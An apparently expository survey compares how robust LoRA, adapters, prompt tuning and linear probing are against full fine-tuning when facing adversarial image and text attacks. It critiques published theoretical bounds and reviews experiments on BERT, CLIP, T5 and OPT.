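# Adversarial robustness of parameter-efficiently tuned models compared with fully fine-tuned ones

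## The tuning methods, the attacks and the measures

Many machine-learning systems begin as a pretrained model, a neural network trained on a large general collection of text or images. A developer who wants the network to sort film reviews or recognise bird species adapts it with a much smaller set of labelled examples. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. Parameter-efficient tuning trains only a small set of weights, often newly added ones, and leaves the rest, called the frozen backbone, unchanged. Models tuned either way make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, usually so slightly that a person would still read or see them correctly. Researchers have not settled which way of tuning leaves a model easier to fool.

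Parameter-efficient tuning could plausibly make a model more or less robust than full fine-tuning would. Updating every weight can overwrite pretrained features that happen to resist attack, while freezing the backbone preserves them. But freezing also preserves the backbone's weaknesses, and a few thousand trainable parameters may be too few to correct them.

The choice matters in practice because tuning with few parameters has become common. Azure OpenAI, Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI all sell managed tuning based on LoRA, a method explained below, according to *ALTO* (2026). Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a service that uses LoRA to tune several OpenAI models. Other parameter-efficient methods are rare by comparison. Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of models, examined 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one such method and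 found that 98.4% of them mention LoRA (*Beyond LoRA*, 2026).

The use of parameter-efficient tuning varies by type of model. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, mapped about 63,000 models on Hugging Face. They found that developers adapt recent generative models, such as the language model Llama 3 and the image generator Flux, overwhelmingly with small add-on modules, but adapt discriminative models, such as image classifiers, almost exclusively by full fine-tuning. Download figures suggest even less use of parameter-efficient tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models derived by supervised fine-tuning, and 5% to models that went through parameter-efficient tuning as a second round of adaptation. The difference in how developers tune generative and discriminative models makes the robustness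 research harder to apply, since most of the experiments use classifiers, where a wrong answer is easy to count.

The appeal of parameter-efficient tuning is mainly that it uses less memory. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, takes about 60 gigabytes and LoRA takes about 23, according to *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026). The loss in ordinary accuracy is small. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison that used the same training procedure for both methods over 10 to 20 random seeds. LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. If the methods differ much more than that in robustness, the difference ought to affect which one is chosen.

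### Where each method acts

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (word pieces for text, small square patches for images) and represents each token as a vector, 768 numbers long in the common "base" size. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the base size. In each block, an attention layer combines information across tokens, using separate weight matrices to compute queries, keys, values and outputs. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. After the last block, a classification layer turns the result into one score per class.

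Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights. Linear probing trains only a new final classification layer on top of the frozen backbone, so an altered image produces exactly the same internal features as before tuning, and only the final layer's weighting of them is new. Other parameter-efficient methods for classification usually train a new final layer too, along with whatever they add inside the network.

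An adapter is a small trainable bottleneck layer in each block. It shrinks a token's vector from 768 numbers to, say, eight, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 768 and adds it to the original vector. Designs differ in where they place the adapter. Hua, Gu and colleagues, in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, put one after the feed-forward layer of every block. Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, test two designs: one with adapters after both the attention and the feed-forward layer, and AdaptFormer, whose adapter runs in parallel with the feed-forward layer.

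LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no new layer. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, in the form of a product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

h = Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. LoRA rests on the hypothesis, set out in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), that the changes fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix have a low intrinsic rank, so the product BA can approximate them. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a rank-8 update to it has 768 × 8 numbers in B and 8 × 768 in A, a total of 12,288, or about 2% as many. Applied to the query and value matrices of all twelve blocks, LoRA trains 294,912 parameters in a network of roughly 86 million.

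*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) explains that, after training, a developer can add BA to W and discard the two thin matrices. The merged model has exactly the same shape as the original, so it differs from a fully fine-tuned model only in the values of its weights. Any difference in robustness must therefore come from how each method allowed training to change those values.

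Bias-only tuning, usually called BitFit, updates only the constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. The matrix above has 768 of them. (IA)³ learns factors that scale the activations inside a block, and Compacter is an adapter whose matrices are built from fewer parameters. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compare (IA)³ and Compacter with BitFit, LoRA, ordinary adapters, linear probing and full fine-tuning.

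Prefix and prompt methods leave the model's weights unchanged and train extra vectors that the attention layers use. Prefix tuning adds trained key and value vectors to every attention layer. Prompt tuning, in its simplest form, adds trained input vectors to the real tokens before the first block; these vectors need not correspond to any word. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds such vectors alongside the patches of an image. Its shallow version adds prompts only before the first block, while its deep version adds a new set before every block. Twenty shallow prompts at width 768 contain 15,360 parameters, close to the size of a single rank-8 LoRA update.

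The word "prompt" has a second use that causes confusion. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) append an ordinary phrase with a blank in it to each text and train the model to fill the blank, updating every weight. This is full fine-tuning with a different output format, not prompt tuning.

Kliukovkin read the configuration files of 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven widely used language models. The median rank was 16, and 75.4% of the adapters changed all seven linear projections in a block, while only 9.5% changed just the query and value projections. Hua and colleagues and Ruan and colleagues, however, apply LoRA only to the query and value matrices, and Ruan and colleagues use rank 8 by default. Li and colleagues adapt the four attention matrices but not the feed-forward layer. These experiments therefore adapt less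 of the model than most published adapters do. Accuracy results suggest that the difference matters. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites earlier work on LLaMA 7B in which query-and-value adapters fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it.

### Attacks on images

A linear model shows why tiny changes can do so much. Suppose a classifier takes 100 inputs between 0 and 1, multiplies each by 0.1, adds up the products and answers "cat" if the total passes a threshold. An attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image. Changing one input moves the score by 0.003. Raising all 100 together moves it by

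100 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 0.31,

and every image whose score lies within 0.31 below the threshold becomes a "cat". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03, so the damage comes from coordination across inputs. It also grows with their number. With 10,000 inputs weighted 0.01 each, the weight vector has the same length as before, but the attacker can now move the score by 3.1. A colour image at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 inputs.

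The attack budget, ε, is the most that an attack may change any pixel. Over a small enough region, the gradient gives a good linear approximation of the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to keep low. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within the limit. A number after the name gives the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM because recomputing the gradient lets it follow the curvature of the loss.

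Budgets vary widely between studies. Li and colleagues allow 1/255 and take 15 steps, Ruan and colleagues allow 0.01 (about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and take five, and Hua and colleagues allow 8/255 and take ten. In the 100-input example, these budgets would move the score by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.31. A model that classifies 40% of images correctly under the smallest budget might well classify none correctly under the largest, so only comparisons within a study, under one budget, are very informative about tuning methods.

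PGD can also make a model look more robust than it is. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient, so the attack gets stuck where a better search would succeed. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, guards against this with a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, a third looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, and the fourth tries random square patches of colour and needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Scores under AutoAttack are therefore usually lower than under PGD, and more trustworthy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both, so readers can see whether a ranking depends on the attack.

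All these attacks except the random search are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered images on one model and tries them on another. Transfer attacks matter particularly for parameter-efficient tuning because the frozen backbone is often public even when the trained part is secret. An adaptive attack is designed against the complete defended model, including any learned prompts and any extra steps the defence performs at test time. AutoAttack is fixed, so it does not count as adaptive when it leaves out any of those extra steps.

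### Attacks on text

Attacks on text need different methods because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount such as 8/255. They search through discrete replacements instead. TextFooler ranks the words of a sentence by how much the model's confidence falls when each one is missing. Starting with the most important word, it tries near-synonyms from a table of word vectors, discards those that change the part of speech or shift the meaning of the sentence too far, and stops when the predicted label flips. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency) takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and orders the replacements by combining each word's importance with the drop in confidence that its best substitute causes. BertAttack uses a language model to propose substitutes. Misspelling attacks change characters within words.

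The choice of attack affects measured robustness at least as much here as it does for images. Raman and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It classified 93.6% of unaltered test sentences correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.3% under BertAttack, 65.4% under a word-replacement version of the TextBugger attack, 45.2% under misspellings and 40.2% under TextFooler.

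Attacks on text may also change its meaning. An image perturbed within a budget of 8/255 nearly always still shows the same object, but a "synonym" can turn a mild review into a hostile one, and then the model's new answer is not an error. When Raman and colleagues asked people to label the texts, their accuracy was 11% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, and they were 23% more likely to think that someone had tampered with them. Scores under word substitution therefore understate robustness somewhat. This affects comparisons between two tuning methods less than it affects absolute scores, provided that examples with changed meanings are about equally common for both methods.

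Fixed adversarial test sets remove the need to run an attack. AdvGLUE (2021) contains standard language-understanding examples altered by attacks on other models and then checked by people. For Adversarial NLI (2019), human writers kept composing examples until one fooled a model. These sets test every tuned model on the same inputs, and their labels are cleaner. However, the inputs are not optimised against the model under test, so a good score is evidence of resistance to transferred attacks but weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker who can query the model.

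All of these attacks alter inputs after training. Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data or the pretrained model, is a different threat.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to maximise the current model's loss. Hua and colleagues write the objective in a form that covers every tuning method. With θ for the frozen parameters and φ for the trainable ones, it is

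min over φ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ, φ) ].

Here x is an input, y its correct label, δ the alteration, L the loss and E the average over the training data. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel may change by more than the budget ε. The inner maximisation is the attack, which in practice is approximated with a few steps of PGD; Hua and colleagues use seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The outer minimisation is the training, which may change only φ.

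In full fine-tuning, the tuned parameters φ are the whole model and the set of frozen parameters θ is empty. In linear probing, φ is the last layer. LoRA also tunes its thin matrices, and visual prompt tuning also tunes the prompts. The attack always works on the complete network, because the loss depends on both θ and φ. The attacker can therefore exploit any weakness in the backbone, while the defender can adjust only φ. How much this reduces robustness must depend on θ, which may come from robust pretraining, meaning pretraining that used adversarial training.

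The asymmetry also reduces the savings from parameter-efficient tuning. Each PGD step used to find δ requires backpropagating gradients through every block to the pixels, even if the blocks' weights are frozen. Parameter-efficient adversarial training still saves memory because it stores no updates for the frozen weights, but it cannot avoid the computation needed for the attack.

The inner maximisation is again difficult for text because words are discrete. Raman and colleagues instead alter the vectors that represent the words inside the model, using a single gradient step as in FGSM. The resulting vectors need not match any real word, so adversarial training on text prepares a model for a somewhat different attack from the word substitutions later used to test it.

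### How CLIP classifies

Much of the work on images uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. CLIP has no classification layer, so to classify an image, a user writes one description per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", encodes the image and the descriptions, and picks the class whose description has the vector closest to the image's. This requires no training on those classes. An attacker alters the pixels until the image's vector is closer to a wrong description's vector than to the correct one's.

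A developer can therefore tune either the text side or the image side. Learned text prompts replace the words "a photo of a" with trainable vectors, which changes the embeddings of the descriptions but not the image encoder. Visual prompts, LoRA in the image encoder and full tuning of that encoder all change how pixels map to a vector, which is the mapping the attack targets.

### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. The attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors, which equals the accuracy drop divided by clean accuracy.

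These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Ruan and colleagues tuned a vision transformer on 19 small image datasets, including a "structured" group of eight with tasks such as counting objects or judging distance. On that group, PGD reduced average accuracy from 35.90% to 5.13% for linear probing and from 55.10% to 18.93% for LoRA. Linear probing had the smaller drop, about 31 points compared with 36. But LoRA classified more than three times as many attacked images correctly, and the attack success rate calculated from these averages is lower for LoRA, at about 66% compared with 86% for linear probing.

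The drop in accuracy is misleading here because it can't exceed a model's clean accuracy. LoRA's drop of 36.18 points is larger than linear probing's clean accuracy, so linear probing would have had the smaller drop even if it had misclassified every attacked image. Ruan and colleagues conclude from drops that linear probing is more robust than the parameter-efficient methods they tested, but robust accuracy on the structured tasks supports the opposite conclusion. Robust accuracy is the better guide for choosing a model to deploy against an attacker, alongside clean accuracy to show how much accuracy on unattacked images was given up for robustness. A drop is informative mainly when the two models have about the same clean accuracy.

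## Theoretical arguments about trainable parameters and vulnerability

Theorists have argued both that training more weights makes a model easier to fool and that training fewer does. Neither argument holds in general as published, but each contains an idea that experiments can test. A third argument, about inputs that a frozen encoder cannot distinguish, is sound but applies only to tuning methods that leave the encoder unchanged.

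### Weak features

The case against training many weights starts from a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which shows how an accurate classifier can be fragile. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

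With η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time, more often than the strong feature's. But an attacker allowed to change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%.

Li and colleagues extend this model to fine-tuning. Their pretrained classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1/d and ignores x₁. Tuning then adds another 1/d to the weights of k weak features. If the true label is +1 and the weak features are numbered from 1 to d, the classifier's score is

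(1/d)(x₁ + … + x_d) + (1/d)(x₁ + … + x_k),

and its mean is (d + k)η/d. Li and colleagues give its variance as (d + k)/d². A normal variable is positive 99% of the time if its mean is at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero, so 99% accuracy requires

(d + k)η/d ≥ 2.33 √(d + k)/d, or η ≥ 2.33/√(k + d).

The bound falls as k grows. Li and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning, where k = d, makes a model more vulnerable because it lets the model reach high accuracy by combining many features that are each barely related to the label.

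The variance is wrong, however. The k updated features already appear in the first sum, so the second sum doesn't bring in fresh, independent noise. It doubles the weight on noise that is already there, and doubling a weight quadruples the variance it contributes. The k updated features contribute 4/d² each and the other d − k contribute 1/d² each, which makes (d + 3k)/d² in total. The corrected requirement is

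η ≥ 2.33 √(d + 3k)/(d + k).

For d = 10,000 the two versions give:

| Weights updated (k) | Published bound on η | Corrected bound on η |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0233 | 0.0233 |
| 5,000 | 0.0190 | 0.0246 |
| 10,000 | 0.0165 | 0.0233 |

When k = d, tuning doubles every weight. This does not change the sign of any score, so the fully tuned classifier makes the same prediction as the pretrained one on every input, attacked or not, and full fine-tuning does not have the predicted effect. Updating half the weights does have an effect, but it contradicts the argument. Equally useful features receive unequal weights, which wastes information, so the features need to be about 5% stronger to compensate.

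Even a correct formula of this kind would have little bearing on attacks, because η describes the data and is the same for every tuning method. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by ε against the label, the mean score becomes (d + k)(η − ε)/d, which reaches zero at ε = η for any k. The budget that reduces the classifier to guessing therefore doesn't depend on how many weights were updated.

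Another problem is that Li and colleagues define k as the number of weights that change. LoRA trains few parameters, but the product BA generally changes every entry of the matrix it is added to, so LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same k in any matrix that LoRA adapts. BitFit is a better match for the small-k case.

The underlying intuition can survive if the classifier uses the strong feature too. Suppose x₁ has weight 0.1 and n of the 10,000 weak features have weight 1/10,000 each, with η = 0.03. For inputs where x₁ is correct, the mean score under attack is

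0.1(1 − ε) + (n/10,000)(0.03 − ε).

With n = 5,000 it reaches zero at a budget of about 0.19, and with n = 10,000 at about 0.12. Relying on more weak features therefore makes this classifier easier to fool. But its vulnerability depends on the weight on weak features relative to the strong one, and a method with few trainable parameters can also change that ratio. A single trained factor that scales a shared activation, as in (IA)³, could amplify thousands of weak features at once.

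A better prediction follows from the original result of Tsipras and colleagues, who prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with error rate e on unaltered inputs has robust accuracy of at most pe/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 this bound is 19e, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one with 96% may have up to 76%. The bound holds for every classifier on this data, regardless of how many weights were trained.

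If real tasks resemble the toy problem, robustness should eventually fall as clean accuracy rises, whatever the tuning method. A method that looks robust because it fits the task less well should lose most of its robustness advantage when methods are compared at equal clean accuracy. Li and colleagues measured robustness and clean accuracy repeatedly during tuning, and those measurements are better evidence for this than their bound.

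### Disturbances outside the trained subspace

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, argue that training fewer parameters makes a model more sensitive. They write the tuned weights as θ₀ + PΦ, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, Φ holds the few trained parameters and P maps them to a change in the full weights. Training stops when the gradient of the loss is zero in the directions that P allows, though it may still be far from zero in others. In LoRA, which adds a trained product BA to a weight matrix W, training can stop once GAᵀ = 0 and BᵀG = 0, even if G, the gradient with respect to W, is not zero.

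Moving the weights by a small amount v changes the loss L by approximately

v·∇L + ½ vᵀHv,

where ∇L is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. At a minimum over all the weights, the first term is zero and a small disturbance has only a second-order effect. After parameter-efficient tuning, the first term remains for any part of v outside the trained subspace. From this, Liu and colleagues' Theorem 4 concludes that a disturbance always raises the loss more after parameter-efficient tuning than after full fine-tuning.

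This argument is right that the first-order term can be large, but the term can have either sign, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the loss is ½a² + ½(b − 1)². Full fine-tuning reaches a = 0, b = 1, where moving b by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by 0.005. If b is frozen at 0 and only a is trained, tuning stops at a = 0, b = 0. Moving b to −0.1 then raises the loss by 0.105, 21 times as much, but moving b to +0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, because it brings the model closer to the optimum that training could not reach with b frozen.

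The published proof shows a positive difference only for a disturbance chosen to maximise it, so it doesn't support the word "always". Three other steps also fail. One sets the cross term between the parts of the disturbance inside and outside the subspace to zero because they are orthogonal, but H⁻¹ can mix orthogonal directions. Another uses an inequality in which curvature restricted to the subspace produces at least as large a loss term as the full H⁻¹ does, but the inequality is reversed when H is positive definite and the directions in P are orthonormal. A third relies on H³ > H, which is false when the curvatures are below 1. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that a small *worst-case* change to the weights raises the loss to first order if the gradient outside the subspace is not zero, and only to second order at a full minimum.

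This result still concerns the weights, because the disturbance in the proof is an error added to the training gradient, which changes the final weights. An attacker at test time changes only the input.

The best bridge between the two uses the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W. For an input x and an alteration δ,

W(x + δ) = (W + Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²) x.

So altering the input has the same effect on the network's output as leaving the input alone and adding a rank-one matrix to W. (A vision transformer applies W to each patch separately, so reproducing an attack on a whole image usually requires a matrix of higher rank.) LoRA and prompt tuning usually leave this first matrix frozen. When they do, an attack on the input is equivalent to a disturbance entirely outside the trained subspace, which is where Liu and colleagues argue the danger lies.

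*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same multiplicative structure to relate a network's sensitivity to its weights to its sensitivity to its inputs. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) gives an explicit inequality for a network's output f:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W f‖.

If small changes to the weights W barely affect the output, then small changes to the input x barely affect it either, provided that ‖W‖/‖x‖ isn't large.

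The bridge doesn't extend Theorem 4 to adversarial attacks, though, because training sets the average gradient to zero, while an attacker works on one input at a time. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) uses this point to give a counterexample to a published robustness guarantee. Three training examples have the same input, x = 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0, so the best classifier assigns label 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the three examples cancel, but none of them is zero. Lowering the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232. The guarantee, which had dropped the first-order term, allowed for an increase of only 0.000011.

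The omission also matters in real networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of five image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 by 0.1% of their length. The median first-order term was 10.6 times the curvature term that the guarantee had kept. Full fine-tuning therefore lacks its supposed advantage of removing first-order sensitivity to an altered input.

The inequality also works in only one direction, since a network can be very sensitive to changes in its weights but insensitive to changes in its inputs. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) compares three networks of different sizes with the same decision boundary. They were equally robust to altered inputs, but the larger ones were more robust to adversarial changes in their weights.

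Liu and colleagues' argument would be most plausible on hard tasks, where parameter-efficient tuning leaves a substantial training loss that full fine-tuning could remove. It should matter much less on easy classification tasks. The gradient of the usual classification loss is proportional to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so a model that fits every training example with near certainty generally has small gradients on each one, in both frozen and trained directions. If full fine-tuning were much more robust on tasks that both methods fit almost perfectly, the cause would have to be some other mechanism. Liu and colleagues also tested tuned language models on adversarial text, which gives more direct evidence on the question than the theorem does.

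Theorem 1, a simpler result in the same work, applies directly to attacked inputs. Full fine-tuning can produce every model that LoRA or BitFit can, so its most robust possible model is at least as robust as theirs. (This doesn't strictly hold for adapters and prompts, because the original network may have no weights that could imitate an added layer or token.) Adversarial training aims for the most robust model, so full fine-tuning should be able to reach a lower loss on attacked training examples, though it might still do worse on new examples if the training set is small and the model overfits. The theorem can't be used to predict the results of ordinary training, which doesn't aim for robustness.

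### The size and rank of an update

Recent work on LoRA moves the question away from the number of trained parameters. When an attack changes the input of an adapted layer by δ, the layer's output changes by

Wδ + BAδ.

The frozen weights produce the first term and the LoRA update produces the second. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this split in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* to argue that a large update can amplify a disturbance, and they add a penalty on the size of the LoRA matrices to the training loss. They claim no guarantee, and their tests use typing errors, deletions, synonyms and paraphrases rather than attacks optimised against the model.

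The same split applies to full fine-tuning, with an unrestricted change ΔW in place of BA. LoRA's update is not necessarily smaller, since even a rank-one matrix can be arbitrarily large, but its rank does limit the number of directions it affects. With rank 8 and width 768, BAδ is zero for every δ in a 760-dimensional space of possible alterations, so a single LoRA update can't change the layer's sensitivity to them. This should limit both how much ordinary LoRA tuning can harm a robust backbone and how much adversarial training with LoRA can repair a fragile one. The limit is loose in practice, because updates in many layers act together.

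*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* argues that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure. If this means attacks on different inputs share a few directions, a low-rank update might counteract a good part of them. But the update would have to be trained to do so, which ordinary tuning on unaltered examples does not do.

Shi and Ma (2026), in *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing*, give the most careful analysis of how rank relates to sensitivity, though for a different problem. In matrix sensing, the analyst recovers an unknown low-rank matrix from noisy linear measurements and chooses the rank of the matrices to search over. They find that raising this search rank generally makes the solution more sensitive to noise, but that two solutions of the same rank can differ greatly in sensitivity. By steering the optimisation towards less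 sensitive solutions, they cut sensitivity by 18–29% for one type of measurement and by 87–89% for another, without losing accuracy.

The noise here is in the data used to fit the matrix, so it resembles errors in a training set more than altered test inputs. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also concerns training data, presenting a theory of LoRA under deliberate poisoning. Still, if the number of parameters doesn't determine robustness even in a problem this simple, it is unlikely to do so in a transformer. Experiments that vary only the LoRA rank may well find no steady trend, and robustness could differ more between two training recipes at the same rank than between two ranks.

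### Collisions in a frozen encoder

The remaining argument needs no approximation. Let g be a frozen encoder that turns an image into a feature vector, and let h be whatever sits on top of it. Take a picture of a cat, x, and a picture of a dog, x′. Suppose that an attacker can alter both within the budget so that their features coincide:

g(x + δ) = g(x′ + δ′).

Then h receives the same vector for both altered pictures and must give the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Training h cannot fix this, because the vector lacks the information needed to tell the pictures apart.

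Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) derive a limit on robust accuracy from this in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*. They draw a graph that connects two examples of different classes whenever an attacker can make their features collide. For any classifier built on g, the probabilities of classifying two connected examples correctly under attack sum to at most 1. So if a test set of 1,000 images contains 300 colliding pairs that share no images, at least 300 images will be misclassified under attack, and robust accuracy can't exceed 70%.

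The budget an attacker needs to make two inputs collide depends on the encoder. Without an encoder, the attacker has to move both inputs to their midpoint, which takes half the distance between them. For example, the points (0, 0) and (6, 8) are 10 apart in Euclidean distance, so each needs a budget of 5. If the encoder keeps only the first coordinate, the attacker only has to change both first coordinates to 3, which takes a budget of 3. Bhagoji and colleagues show that, for any linear encoder, the required budget is half the length of the part of the difference between the inputs that the encoder preserves.

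For deep encoders, collisions have to be found by numerical search. On two-class tasks made from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of digits and clothes), Bhagoji and colleagues found that two ordinary design choices, layers that reduce the number of dimensions and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), could make the limit considerably stricter. PGD was poor at finding collisions and they had to write their own algorithm, so a failed PGD search is weak evidence that an encoder has none.

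Exact collisions are an extreme case. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, cover the more common situation in which an attack moves the features some distance. Let f_j be the score of class j and W_j the corresponding row of the final linear layer. If the model predicts class y for an image, no attack within the budget can change that prediction as long as it moves the features by less than

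|f_y − f_j| / ‖W_y − W_j‖

for every other class j. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. When Nern and colleagues trained a linear layer for CIFAR-10 on a backbone that had undergone robust pretraining on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 42.2%, but only 13.4% of images met the condition.

How far attacks move the features also depends on the images, so a frozen encoder evidently protects some tasks better than others. On a backbone robustly pretrained on ImageNet, attacks moved the features by 2.75 on average for Intel Image, a dataset of outdoor scenes, and linear probing had 85.3% robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, enlarged to fit the model, the average was 15.7 and robust accuracy was 15.8%.

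These limits apply only to what is built on top of the frozen encoder, and they don't imply that full fine-tuning will be more robust. In Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, full fine-tuning reached 38.4% robust accuracy from the ImageNet backbone, well above linear probing, but only 3.9% from the CIFAR-100 backbone, far below linear probing. Full fine-tuning can separate features that collide, but training on unaltered images does little to encourage this and can just as easily create new collisions.

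The collision argument applies to linear probing and to learned text prompts for CLIP, because both leave the image encoder unchanged. It still applies when the prompt is adjusted to each image, as long as the adjustment uses only the same image features. It mostly does not apply to LoRA, adapters and visual prompts inside the image encoder, because they change g. For these methods, the only collisions that must remain are those that arise before the first block they alter. In a base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, the frozen layer before the first block maps each patch's 768 colour values to 768 numbers, so it can keep all images distinct.

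This difference should show most clearly in adversarial training. With an ordinary pretrained encoder, training only a new final layer or a text prompt should add little robustness, however long the training runs, while methods that change the encoder should add more. The gap should shrink after robust pretraining, at least on images similar to those used in pretraining. If a learned text prompt seems to make an undefended CLIP model highly robust, the attack was most likely too weak. An adaptive attack on the image encoder could confirm this.

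## Attacks on language models tuned without a defence

Experiments on text have given conflicting results about which tuning method makes a model harder to fool. Han, Pang and Wu (2021), in *Robust Transfer Learning with Pretrained Language Models through Adapters*, found that adapters did better than full fine-tuning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that LoRA made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues found full fine-tuning more robust, which they present as support for their Theorem 4.

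The studies differ in their tests as well as their results. Han and colleagues and Yang and colleagues attacked each tuned model separately, searching for alterations that fooled that particular model. Liu and colleagues tested every model on the same existing adversarial texts. This choice can change which model ranks as more robust. Suppose 100 word swaps fool model A and 100 fool model B, but only 40 fool both. Separate attacks find 100 errors in each model. A fixed test set made from the swaps that fooled A causes 100 errors in A and 40 in B, so B looks much more robust even though the two are equally vulnerable. Separate attacks therefore give the fairer comparison, provided the search works equally well on both models.

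### Fresh attacks

Han and colleagues tuned BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, on the film-review sentences of SST-2, once with full fine-tuning and once with adapters, and attacked both versions with PWWS. Before the supervised training, they further pretrained both versions to predict masked words in the task's own text, updating only the adapters in the adapter version. The adapter version had the lower attack success rate. This result appears in a single graph of the success rate against the length of the extra pretraining, with no numbers in the text.

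A difference in ordinary accuracy is unlikely to explain the result. The adapter model classified 92.78% of unaltered SST-2 sentences correctly, and the plain fully fine-tuned model 92.32%. But the two models' training differed in more than which weights were trained. The adapter model had a learning rate five times as high, 20 epochs instead of 10, and a maximum text length of 256 tokens instead of 128, and any of these differences could affect robustness.

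The difference may also be due to random variation. When Han and colleagues trained each version ten times on another task, changing only the random seed, accuracy varied much more under full fine-tuning than with adapters. They mention no repeated runs for the attack. Their explanation, that full fine-tuning overfits and so reacts too strongly to small changes, is plausible, but one attack on one dataset is weak evidence for it.

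Yang and colleagues used larger models and a different attack. Theirs computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors that represent the words, which shows which words matter most. It gathers possible replacements for an influential word and discards those whose vectors are too dissimilar. It then picks the replacement that moves the text's vector furthest in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats the process on the altered text. The results on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, were:

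| Model | Tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-770M | Without LoRA | 90.67 | 14.99 | 83.47 |
| T5-770M | LoRA | 90.48 | 15.36 | 83.12 |
| OPT-1.3B | Without LoRA | 91.35 | 74.48 | 18.47 |
| OPT-1.3B | LoRA | 92.31 | 75.15 | 18.59 |
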